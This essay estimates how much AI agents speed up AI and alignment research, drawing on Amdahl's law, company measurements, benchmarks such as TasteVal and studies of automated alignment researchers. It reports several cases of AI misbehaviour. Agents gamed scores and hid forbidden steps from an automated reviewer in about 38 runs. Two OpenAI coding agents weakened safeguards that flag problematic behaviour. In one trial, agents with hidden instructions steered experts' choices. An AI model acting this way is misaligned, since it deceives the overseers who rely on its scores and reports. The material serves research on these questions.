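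The paper uses this to examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of computing power and a fixed human staff. Progress makes further progress harder, so sustained acceleration requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the efficiency of AI and the ceiling. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort doubles efficiency 1.07 times, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and the ceiling 3.45 times, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both figures exceeded one in 49 percent of the 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of them all. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain.

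The elasticity accounts for only about 2 percent of the uncertainty in that answer, because the ceiling rises quickly in the model even without substitution. With σ at zero, the central estimate would fall from 3.45 to 1.35, which is still above one. σ strongly affects how high the ceiling is at a given moment, but whether research accelerates depends more on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks.

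Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over work from people. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From this trend and data on task lengths, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. The paper attributes slightly under half of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power for training.

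This step carries over least well to alignment. It assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. A ten-minute judgement about what an ambiguous transcript implies is well within the time horizon of current models, yet people may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. The estimate for the ceiling is therefore probably too optimistic for alignment research. The speedup model also errs in the other direction, by treating AI with better taste than any human as just a more plentiful supply of ordinary taste. Separately, it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

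### The dispute over AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how much AI would speed up AI research at each stage of its development. A "superhuman AI researcher" would multiply the pace of research by 25, a "superintelligent AI researcher" by 250, and an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task by 2,000.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argued that well-chosen experiments were unlikely to make up for slow implementation in time. AI learns to implement experiments long before it learns to choose them, so for a long time it will lack the skill that is supposed to compensate for its other weaknesses. The essay also listed work that the AI 2027 forecast hardly explored, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and testing safety.

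Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered that the essay had misread the milestones. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* quotes him as saying that each one refers to "the capability of the weakest bottlenecking capability". A superhuman AI researcher has to beat human researchers at every part of the job, including the part that would otherwise hold up the rest, so an AI that is still poor at choosing experiments has not reached the milestone. Another reply imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than normal. Mathematics also involves many different tasks, but those mathematicians could already do them or learn to, so the variety would not slow them down.

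The essay's author accepted the correction and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone, but replied that such demanding milestones might take longer to reach. On this reading, even a "superhuman coder" must be able to plan and manage months of work, and developers must build it without a superhuman coder's help.

Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's forecasters, expected smaller gaps between skills than the essay assumed. He argued that programming tasks that take a person months are often vague and have few intermediate results that anyone can check. Training AI to do them should therefore be nearly as hard as training it for fuzzier work, and AI should acquire both skills at about the same time. The author still suspected that the largest speedup estimates were too high, but conceded that this might be wrong and named progress on messy, hard-to-check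 tasks as one of the main things that would settle the question.

Both sides ended up with a defensible position. Amdahl's law does not limit an AI that has no slow tasks, but this reply is true by definition and leaves open how long AI will be strong at some tasks and weak at others. The forecasters' later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) assumed smaller speedups before full automation than AI 2027 had. Alignment researchers are working in that period now, so the ceiling still applies to them to the extent that their tasks cannot replace one another.

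### From a fourfold personal gain to an overall speedup

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. After Redwood Research questioned the figure, commenters argued about whether fourfold gains for individuals would make the whole company four times faster.

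One commenter said they would not, because if the tightest bottleneck widens fourfold, the company can go only as fast as the next-tightest one allows. The same commenter suspected that people who are asked about a new model think of the tasks that used to fill their days, which the model has just sped up, and forget the ones that fill their days now. A second commenter agreed about real bottlenecks but doubted that most slow work was one, because some of it was never strictly necessary and was only worth doing at the old relative speeds, and enough fast work could replace part of the rest. A third asked whether the company wouldn't simply move resources to the new bottleneck.

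To put their disagreement into numbers, suppose AI speeds up half of the company's work fourfold and leaves the other half unchanged, and that people can change tasks. The overall speedup is 1.6 if σ is 0, 1.8 if it is 0.5, 2 if it is 1, and 2.5 if it is 2. Substitution could recover some of the speedup lost under Amdahl's law, but no plausible amount would make the overall speedup fourfold.

Other estimates from the same company show how wide the gap can be. In an earlier survey, 16 staff reported an average gain of about 2.5-fold from Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Amodei put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 percent. The two numbers probably measure different things. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone on Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter of 2026 is about 2.5-fold.

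The elasticity also matters when labour has to be combined with computing power. Redwood Research assumes that the two substitute with σ equal to 1. It calculates that making all staff four times faster would speed up AI progress 1.75-fold, and that doubling the pace of progress would require making them about 5.3 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what it observed. The company has not published its method. But Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.95 if half of a process goes 40 times faster and nothing can replace the other half, so different assumptions about substitution could alone produce a gap this large.

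### Chains and bets in alignment research

Some alignment work succeeds only if every part of it does. Suppose a developer's argument that a model is safe rests on five claims, all of which have to be true. One might be that the tests cover the dangerous situations, and another that the model behaves the same way whether or not it can tell it is being tested. If each claim independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, the argument has a 59 percent chance of holding. Even if agents confirmed four of the claims with certainty, that chance would rise only to 90 percent, and only work on the fifth claim could raise it further.

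A developer can look for a second argument that reaches the same conclusion by another route. With two fully independent arguments, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one holds. If they share one of their five claims, the chance falls to 79 percent, and adding more arguments that rely on that claim can't raise it above 90 percent. Extra work is a good substitute here only when it doesn't depend on the weak claim.

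In the search for new methods, one success can make up for many failures. A field that explores twenty unrelated ways of supervising advanced AI needs only one or two of them to work, and agents make it easy to explore more. Finding new methods is the best case for high substitution in alignment, and the random search through methods for making a model honest is a small example.

This depends on the bets being different. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one would. Copies of one model may well favour the same ideas and overlook the same problems. If all twenty methods in the honesty example depended on a single assumption with a 5 percent chance of being true, trying them all would succeed at most 5 percent of the time, rather than 64 percent.

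Researchers also have to identify which methods work. Of 20 methods chosen at random, one should work on average. If the team's test wrongly passes 10 percent of the failures, about two useless methods will pass along with it. Six methods chosen with good taste would produce about 0.9 real successes and 0.5 false ones on average. Running more experiments can therefore replace taste, but it leaves more doubtful results for somebody to interpret.

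A single elasticity for all of alignment research hides this difference. Experiments can probably replace good choices of direction fairly well where researchers can trust the score, but neither does much to replace the interpretation of results. Suppose that in the invented project, the four tasks other than interpretation substitute for one another with σ equal to 1, but nothing can substitute for interpretation. The overall speedup is then 4.1, between the 3.0 of Amdahl's formula and the 4.5 that would result if σ were 1 for all five tasks. Even if the other four tasks took no time, the project would still need its ten days of interpretation, which would limit the speedup to 10. Applying Tadepalli's 0.61 to all five tasks would raise that limit to 124.

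## Coding, running experiments and reading the literature

Coding and running experiments account for 45 of the 67 days that AI saves in the invented project. That saving assumes that AI makes these tasks ten times faster. OpenAI published two sets of measurements, in September and November 2026, that help to test this assumption.

In the first of these, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of one agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. In the follow-up, published on 18 November, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

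These numbers are less dramatic than they look because agents can run around the clock. An agent that never stops runs for three agent-workdays a day, so 3.1 amounts to about one such agent per researcher, and 5.7 to about two. Runtime also counts failed and successful attempts equally. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise objected to the September figure because OpenAI had not shown that scientific output rose in step with agent hours.

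### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete researchers' tasks are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
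| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March.

For its September estimates, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task as a success or a failure and sort it by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison uses an updated method, so its percentages are not directly comparable with September's.

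Excluding uncertain outcomes biases the sample towards tasks whose success is easy to judge. It is easy to check whether an agent has fixed a crashed training job, but if an agent chose a poor comparison for an experiment, there may be no clear evidence of whether it succeeded. If the November figures also exclude uncertain outcomes, they too mostly cover work with a clear outcome.

The November measure is also strict because it doesn't count a task if the agent needed even one correction from a researcher. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one such correction.

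OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be entirely due to better models. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of one kind of three-hour task and 10 percent of another, and never improve. If researchers raise the first kind from 26 to 72 percent of what they delegate, the measured success rate rises from 23 to 46 percent. Such a large shift in delegation seems unlikely in seven months, and some shifts would lower the rate. In September OpenAI observed that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks, which are probably harder for agents than routine tasks of the same length. The true improvement could be smaller or larger than the table suggests.

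### Jaggedness within coding

Within the component task of coding and running experiments, success varies as much between kinds of work as it does over time. EconoTimes reports that from 1 August to 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers.

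Part of the reason may be that a person watching a training run looks for familiar warning signs, while serving code has to fit into a large existing system and meet demands that nobody has written down. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is consistent with this. Cognition finds that models struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. The benchmark scores code on whether it meets the standards that maintainers of open-source software apply before they accept a contribution. Its tasks require changes to 67 percent more files on average than those in the previous version. Six models that had scored between 47 and 55 percent on the previous version scored between 24 and 46 percent on the new one, which suggests that models with similar results on smaller tasks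 can differ widely on larger ones. Claude Opus 5.5 lost nine points, while SWE-2 lost 26, according to Cognition's table.

Agents may help an alignment team more than they help OpenAI as a whole, because the team trains many small models and watches for failures, and seldom builds systems that serve millions of users. But researchers who study a model's internal workings often have to modify inference code, which the agents may be less good at.

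Benchmark results look better than these internal figures. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours with a 50 percent success rate, near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. OpenAI's newer agents fell just short of that rate on real tasks of two to four hours. The two tests differ in what they count as success: METR's tasks are tidier, and OpenAI's researchers may step in for any reason. Still, the gap suggests that a benchmark's time horizon overstates how much research coding a person can delegate without supervision. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a similar result from November, in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work and none met its standard for employees.

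The benchmarks also have defects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Models are also becoming too capable for METR's tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

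### What a success rate is worth in time

To turn a success rate into a task speedup, one has to know how long researchers spend on supervision and on failures. Suppose a task takes a person t hours. Delegating it and checking the result takes c hours, the agent succeeds with probability q, and each failure costs the researcher another r hours. On average, then:

task speedup = t / (c + (1 − q) × r)

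The next table applies OpenAI's success rates to a hypothetical three-hour task that takes half an hour to delegate and check. In one column, the researcher redoes the whole task after a failure, while in the other, an hour of steering is enough to fix the failed attempt. The rates for monitoring and for serving code cover tasks of various lengths, so those rows are only a rough guide.

| Unaided success rate | Speedup if a failure costs three hours | Speedup if a failure costs one hour |
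|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 25% (inference and serving code) | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks, October) | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Doubling the success rate between March and October raises the speedup by about a third in the first column and about a fifth in the second. At these success rates, the speedup depends more on whether a researcher can rescue a failed attempt with little effort. The frequent interventions in OpenAI's data suggest that researchers often can.

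The time spent delegating and checking also limits the speedup. If a three-hour task takes half an hour to delegate and check, even a perfect agent gives only a sixfold speedup. To reach the tenfold speedup in the invented project, a researcher would have to delegate and check that task in 18 minutes, and the agent could never fail. That is plausible for routine jobs such as restarting a crashed run, but much less so for coding a new experiment.

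The formula holds only if the researcher notices every failure. A missed failure can be far worse than losing three hours, particularly in safety work. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, as EconoTimes reports.

Troubleshooting offers some evidence that agents save people's time as well as using up processor hours. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen during 2026 and that one team had stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help had also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which the questions had moved. These declines reflect questions that researchers no longer needed to ask a colleague, but they don't measure how long each answer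 would have taken.

### Agents against human researchers in alignment

OpenAI's figures cover its entire research organisation. Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers tested agents on alignment problems and compared them with people.

In the April study on weak teachers, Wen and colleagues' nine agents scored 0.97 and two human researchers scored 0.23. The agents had far more working time, up to 135 agent-workdays from running day and night for five days, while the two researchers had a week. The researchers never reached 0.97, so nobody knows how long they would have needed, and the study can't be used to calculate a task speedup. It did show that agents can search much further than two people can in a week when a server scores every attempt. People posed the problem, built the scoring and ran the later trial on Anthropic's production system.

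The August study, in which agents repaired ten kinds of misbehaviour, had a larger human baseline. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average). All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas, used each one to train a model three times from different random starting points, and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods.

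The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from their scores and try again, whereas each human idea got one attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people contributed about four ideas per failure. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high with 150 methods, but only about one with four.

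The improvements were real, although their margin over the human ideas is uncertain. For each of the ten failures, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The selected methods kept their gains on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. In Petri's simulated conversations, which played no part in choosing the methods, the repaired models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length.

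When agents worked to improve their score on only one benchmark for a failure, the improvement did not generalise. They needed several benchmarks that tested the same failure in different ways. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request, these included adding a string of characters to the request, using role-play and rewording the request. People chose and validated the sets of benchmarks, on which narrow methods scored badly, so part of the agents' apparent skill at finding general methods comes from those people's work.

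Chen and colleagues also had two groups of 12 agents work for a week on larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The groups reduced all ten failures together. This time the agents optimised the Petri audit scores directly, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the paper version of the study, adds a test closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved before the model was finished. With about 2,400 training examples, the checkpoint came close to the released model's alignment scores. Developers of open-weight models have published alignment training that used a hundred to a thousand times as much data. The result is more encouraging than the production trial in April,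 but the test measured only the ten failures the agents had set out to repair, and a released model has to behave well in many other ways.

Monitoring caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, from the automated reviewer. The monitoring may have missed other cheating.

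For all ten failures, as for deception, people formulated the problem and decided what would count as a genuine repair, and agents did the tasks in between, which take up most of the hours in such a project. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents searching for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight-hour proposal.

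### Reading and synthesising literature

There is much less evidence on how well agents read the literature than on how well they code. In September, OpenAI gave no separate success rate for reading. Agents did all the reading during the August study's runs, but the study's main comparisons test the final methods, and a good method can follow from a mediocre literature survey.

One of its experiments bears on whether a summary of the literature helps researchers choose better. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an idea by one of the human researchers and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given the human idea had to implement it first, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

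The survey may already have contained whatever an experienced researcher would have suggested, or the agents may have moved away from the human ideas so quickly that the starting point made little difference. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every run had the same survey. Chen and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't test whether human ideas help, since the papers the agents read contain many human ideas. A direct test would give the survey to some agents, or human researchers, and withhold it from others.

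Agents that know the literature might only recombine existing methods. An AI judge scored the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, close to the 36 and 41 it gave the human ideas. Chen and colleagues then ran two more agents that could proceed only with methods the judge found sufficiently novel, and the scores rose to 64 and 66. The more novel methods sometimes also performed better. These scores depend on the judge knowing what has already been published, so they also test an AI's knowledge of the literature.

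Reproducing a published result is a more clearly defined task than summarising it. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time on a benchmark for reproducing results in 2024, and reached nearly the maximum score fifteen months later. This helps a researcher who doubts a particular number in a paper. It helps less with synthesising the literature, which requires judging whether five papers on deception measured the same thing, for example, or whether a method failed because the idea was wrong or because the model was too small.

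How far a researcher can rely on an agent's survey depends on how often the agent cites papers that don't exist or don't support the claim, and how often it misses papers that matter. The researcher can find false citations by opening each source, but this takes time. Each method in the August study came with a short paper citing at least five references, so roughly 150 scored methods per failure would bring at least 750 citations, many of them probably repeats. Checking them all at five minutes each would take over 62 hours. The study's monitors compared the code with the rules and with the paper's description of the method, which would catch a misreported experiment but not a misreported source.

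Missing papers are harder to detect because they leave no trace in the survey. Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of coverage. Suppose each finds 30 relevant papers and 25 appear in both. The second search then found 25 of the first one's 30, or 83 percent. If it found the same share of all relevant papers, there are about 36 in total. The two searches found 35 between them, so they missed about one. But if the searches tend to miss the same papers, their results will agree closely and coverage will look better than it is. This might well happen with four librarian agents built on the same model.

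The speedup on reading depends on how much of this checking a project needs. Suppose a survey would take a researcher 40 hours, and an agent's version takes two hours to commission and read. The task speedup is 20 if the researcher trusts it, but only 5 if checking the important citations takes another six hours. False citations do little harm when the survey only supplies methods to try, because experiments will show which methods fail. An overall safety assessment that relies on published findings doesn't have that safeguard, so the citations need checking and the speedup is 5.

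### From activity to speedup

Many of the figures that companies publish measure activity. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at list prices. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI attributed this partly to factors such as a shift towards more expensive models. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had also grown a great deal. From January to September, contributions that OpenAI classified as safety and alignment work rose by 77 percent, measured in workweeks. OpenAI linked this partly to new hires and transferred staff, so the increase doesn't show how much faster each person works.

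The share of code that AI writes also measures activity rather than time saved. If AI wrote 90 percent of the code and saved all the time that code would have taken, engineers would finish their coding ten times as fast. Redwood Research guessed in a 2025 post that the real gain at that share would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value.

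An Anthropic index comes closer to the quantities in Amdahl's formula because it weights tasks by the time they take people. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. If those tasks took no human time and nothing else sped up, the overall speedup would be 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. Supervision would lower that figure, and Claude's help with the other 74 percent would raise it.

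OpenAI's survey of 101 of its people allows a rough estimate of how much an agent-workday adds compared with a human workday. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do as much as ten without, so agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. With 5.7 agent-workdays for each researcher workday, an agent-workday would add about as much as an eighth of a human workday. The true value is higher if respondents imagined falling back on older agents, as they may have. But if an agent-workday were worth a full human workday, they should have been willing to give up 85 percent of the headcount.

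None of these figures is strictly a measured task speedup, which would require timing people on the same task with and without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead estimates how much faster the company as a whole is progressing. For coding, OpenAI has measured how reliable its agents are, but the speedup also depends on hours of supervision, which a success rate doesn't include. Chen and colleagues measured how good the agents' methods were on problems where people had already built the scoring. In that setting, people spend almost no time on each method tried, so the speedup on proposing and testing methods could be very large. Most of the remaining human time goes into defining the failure and building benchmarks that can't easily mislead, and the August study didn't time that work with and without AI.

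## Formulating problems and choosing directions

Researchers may use "taste" to mean any of three skills. The first is formulating a problem, which means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to answer. The second is choosing a research programme, which determines what a team will work on, sometimes for years. The third is choosing the next experiment within a programme, which researchers often do several times a week.

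A team that worries about dishonest models needs all of these skills. To formulate the problem, it could borrow the August study's definition, under which a model deceives if it says something under pressure that it knows to be false. Testing for that requires a way to find out what the model knows, such as asking the same question without the pressure. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times counts as mistaken, not deceptive. But the definition doesn't cover misleading people with true statements or leaving out a fact they need, so a model could pass every test built on it and still deceive people. Whether that gap matters depends on what the team was worried about, which experiments can't determine.

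The team also has to choose a research programme. It could train models to be honest, or look for ways to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. If it chooses training and gets a promising result, it has to pick the next experiment, perhaps repeating the run with a different random seed or trying the method on a larger model.

Some bad research choices take much longer to discover than others. A badly chosen experiment wastes an afternoon, and the mistake usually shows in the score. A bad research programme can take years to fail, and there may be no rival programme to compare it with. Researchers may never notice a bad definition, because all the later experiments rely on it. Developers train models by rewarding good answers, which requires being able to recognise them, so AI will probably learn to choose good experiments before it learns to choose good programmes or formulate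 problems.

### TasteVal

Experiment choice is also the easiest of these skills to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures it on eight open-ended AI research tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. In most tests of AI research, an agent with good ideas can still fail because it writes bad code, so TasteVal splits the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and writes no code for them. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out on a single H100 graphics processor and reports back. Two other AI systems monitor the messages in both directions to enforce the split.

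The Researcher sees a validation score after each scored experiment. It aims to get the best result on a hidden test set within a budget of 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models. Each expert was first paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. None could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

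The measure of taste is a *compute multiplier*, which compares how much processor time two runs need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert has after the full 40, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert takes 10 hours to pass the model's final score, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over repeated runs and then over tasks, using geometric means. They compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units, because comparing a model directly with the experts would give it no credit for going beyond their best score.

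Of the 20 models Jaffe and Sherburn tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the best available models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

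If processor time is ignored, models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The recent jump is in how quickly models reach a good result.

In the invented project, such a model could save time by choosing experiments faster and by choosing better ones. Suppose that half of the ten days for choosing directions was spent choosing experiments, and that AI now makes those choices ten times faster. The project would shrink from 33 days to 29.5, and the overall speedup would rise from 3.0 to 3.4. If better choices also cut the amount of experimenting and interpreting by a factor of 2.3, the project would take 21 days, eight of them spent formulating the problem, and the overall speedup would be 4.8.

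### What TasteVal does not test

TasteVal does not test how well a model formulates problems or chooses research programmes, because its instructions fix both the problem and the score. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their extrapolations to overall AI progress are upper bounds if these skills improve more slowly than experiment choice.

One of their side experiments comes close to problem formulation. They created "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and had no validation set. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison still had the score, so the multipliers understate the models' performance. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often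 used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

Building a stand-in for a hidden score is a small part of formulating a problem. Defining honesty is harder, because an alignment team has no existing score that a good definition would match.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system check whether the models' ideas were new. It sorted 540 final submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined published components, modified one of those components or invented something. It found no inventions in these submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. It also found none in the human submissions, of which 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined published components and 8 percent modified one. These tasks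 may not call for invention, so they can't show whether models are worse at it than people.

The experts kept one clear advantage, which was telling real improvements from random variation. In the strongest human runs in the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random start.

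Evidence from day-to-day research is more limited. Anthropic examined 129 moments between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers took a detour while working with Claude on a problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. Models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that moment. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a score above 50 percent doesn't mean that a model chooses better than a researcher. The rise between the two models is more informative and agrees with TasteVal.

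### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports an index in which the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The index grades work on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

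According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic built the measure from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories in the finest tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Because Claude rated its own contribution, the result may be biased in either direction.

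By August, over 90 percent of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any category that Anthropic measured.

Claude leads a task "from a high-level request", so somebody has usually already decided that the task is worth doing and roughly what would count as finishing it. The share of tasks Claude leads could therefore reach 100 percent while people still formulated every problem. Some tasks on Epoch AI's list are decisions, such as which experiment to run next or whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project. But Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude leads any of those tasks.

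In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) conclude from the rise to 26 percent that companies increasingly hand high-level decisions, including safety assessments, to agents. That claim is stronger than the definition of "leads" supports. It is also stronger than the report's own detailed discussion, which finds that people still set the higher-level directions and control major decisions about whether to proceed. They do make a good case for publishing the levels by category, because an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, and such a line might run for a long time with very little human judgement.

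Other evidence suggests that agents carry out work that people have chosen. Planning was a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. In its economic research, Anthropic found that users of its coding agent decide what to build and the agent decides how. Domain experts succeeded more often and recovered from errors more easily, while coding skill made less difference. An alignment researcher who understands deception but writes poor code may now get more from an agent than a strong programmer who is new to the subject.

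### Who makes a judgement call

Measures like these assume that a person who approves a decision has actually made it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this assumption. For the full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an intervention, to analyse data with Claude Code.

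KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes the study design in more detail. Each participant spent about an hour working with Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and to recommend whether to expand or end it. Participants faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

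Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Both figures would result if the agent determined 72 percent of the choices and participants followed their own preferences in the other 28 percent, agreeing with the coin flip in half of those.

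The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less direct. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, but this difference could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, however, the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

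When participants justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, though a 72-point effect is hard to explain by flexible analysis.

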